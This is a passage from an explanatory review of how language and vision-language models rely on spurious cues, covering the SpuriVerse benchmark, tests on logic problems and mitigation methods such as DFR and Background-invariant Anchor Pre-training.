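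The evidence is clearer for language models, where researchers can change the content of a problem without changing its logic. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) tested GPT-4o on yes-or-no logic problems whose statements agreed with common sense, contradicted it or contained made-up words. GPT-4o got 85% right on the first kind, 67% on the second and 78% on the third. Since the logic was the same, the model was apparently relying partly on whether a statement sounded true. When it reasoned step by step before answering, the gap between the first two kinds shrank from 18 points to about 6. GPT-4o showed no such gap on a harder set of problems about cause and effect, but it also did little better than guessing on them.

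### SpuriVerse

Tests like these start with a shortcut that researchers already suspect. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead looked for shortcuts in a model's natural mistakes. They built the SpuriVerse benchmark as follows:

1. Give GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and keep the 11,225 that it gets wrong.
2. Ask GPT-4o which errors a misleading cue could explain (1,717), and have people check its answers (194 remain).
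3. For each remaining question, generate ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, with the same correct answer in all of them.
4. Keep the question if the cue lowers accuracy by at least 30 points for one of three models.

A model might describe a sunny street as rainy because someone there is holding an umbrella. The resulting set has 124 such patterns, each with one original image and ten synthetic images that contain the cue.

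All 15 models tested did worse than chance on the original images. The best scored 37.9%, compared with 40.7% for random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The scores on the original images are below chance partly because the benchmark contains only questions that GPT-4o got wrong, but they also show that other companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. On the synthetic images, o4-mini scored highest, at 51.5%.

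SpuriVerse doesn't show that such errors are common. The 124 questions are about 0.2% of the original set and 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share could be higher because the strict checks may have excluded many real cases.

Telling a model to watch for misleading cues helped somewhat, and raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning helped more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on patterns that were absent from its fine-tuning data:

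| Fine-tuning data | Original images with misleading cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Synthetic images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Both kinds | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of ignoring misleading cues, and that ordinary accuracy fell because shortcuts are often useful. But the most obvious cue suggests the wrong answer in every synthetic image, so the model may simply have learned to reject the obvious answer. That would also raise accuracy on new patterns and lower it on ordinary questions. A fairer test is to fine-tune on a mixture in which the obvious cue is only sometimes wrong, and there the gain was smaller but still about 30 points. All of these figures are rough because the held-out set contains only about 25 patterns.

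### What is known about the newest models

Shaib and colleagues also tested whether finished models, including GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick, rely on sentence structure. With some words replaced by synonyms, GPT-4o classified short messages as positive or negative with 69% accuracy under "familiar" instructions and 36% under "unfamiliar" ones. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both.

This is weaker evidence than their fine-tuning experiment. They counted an instruction as familiar if the model answered the original wording correctly, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. A model will usually do worse on rewordings of instructions it has failed on, whatever the reason for the failure. They also don't know whether GPT-4o or Llama-4-Maverick was trained on the dataset the instructions came from.

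The newest general-purpose models in these tests, such as o3 and Llama-4-Maverick, date from the first half of 2025. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are not good estimates of their failure rates. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o on the logic problems, so later reasoning models may rely less on such cues. But o3, which also reasons before answering, got only 29.0% on SpuriVerse's original images, so reasoning alone did not solve the problem for images.

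The more recent *SPELUNKA* (October 2026) describes vision-language models as still prone to spurious correlations. It notes that methods for removing a bias from a model's features usually require someone to name the bias first, and that most methods for finding biases need a specific classification task on which to measure errors.

### Which methods are still useful?

Refitting the last layer can't recover the core feature if pretraining hasn't supplied it. Pretraining is most likely to miss the core feature in specialised images, such as medical scans, that look unlike anything in the pretraining data. The first things to try are probably broader or more relevant pretraining and training data that break the correlation. Penalties that widen what one network learns are also meant for this case. Disagreement methods are less suitable because they too depend heavily on a good pretrained network.

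If the network has the core feature but fine-tuning teaches it to rely on the shortcut, DFR and other methods that rebalance the data remain very useful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested pretraining and DFR, separately and together, on satellite images from later years and under-represented regions. Each improved effective robustness, and the combination improved it most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and the combination corrected most of the errors that either had corrected alone.

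A small, balanced dataset can also replace a large biased one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took photographs of women from CelebA and edited a copy of each to change blond hair to another colour or the reverse. Hair colour was then the only consistent difference between the classes. CLIP fine-tuned on just 64 of these images was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA, and it also worked on photographs of men. A network trained from scratch needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. Pretraining made the small dataset sufficient, but the researchers still had to remove the bias from it.

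For language models, Gui and Ji remove the misleading content instead. They use a language model to replace each event in a problem with a random letter, so "the alarm is set" might become "A", and the model being fine-tuned sees only the letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on nearly all the common-sense logic problems, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 100% on new problems of that kind but 58% on those that contradicted common sense. With letters, it scored 99% and 92%. This method deals with shortcuts from both pretraining and fine-tuning, but only where the wording is irrelevant to the answer.

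Zaazou and Thomas developed a similar approach for backgrounds, called Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP). It relies on the finding that a vision-language model's vector for a scene is close to the sum of its vectors for the object and the background. The cosine similarity between the two averages 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. The method works as follows:

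1. Cut an object out of its image and paste it onto $K$ random backgrounds.
2. Average the original model's vectors for these pictures. If $v_{\text{obj}}$ is the object's contribution and $v_k$ that of background $k$, the average is approximately

$$v_{\text{obj}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k.$$

3. Scale this average to length one and use it as the object's target, or anchor.
4. Train the model to produce a vector close to the anchor whenever the object appears, whatever the background.

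As $K$ grows, the background term approaches the same average for every object, so it no longer helps to tell objects apart. With a new last layer trained in the ordinary way, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.1% when the background matched the bird 95% of the time and 91.8% when it always matched, compared with 24.5% for plain CLIP when it always matched.

The method relies on extra information to overcome complete correlation. Its training pictures combine birds and backgrounds at random, which supplies the counterexamples that the Waterbirds training set lacks. They also come from the same two photo collections as Waterbirds. But the pictures alone don't explain the result, because a model trained with labels to classify the same pictures reached only 71.4%.

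BAP also worked on natural photographs. In a test where every car in the training set was on grass and every truck on water, it raised worst-group accuracy by about 30 points over plain CLIP, even though BAP's own training had included other vehicles but no trucks. With 50 objects, it came within three points of its result with about 5,000. Rough outlines are good enough, but using plain boxes around the birds lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 91.6% to 82.5%.

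The main restriction of BAP is that someone has to know that the background is the shortcut and be able to separate it from the object. Zaazou and Thomas note that it would not work on CelebA, where gender and hair colour belong to the same person. BAP also makes the model worse at recognising backgrounds, so it is unsuitable for models that must identify scenes as well as objects.
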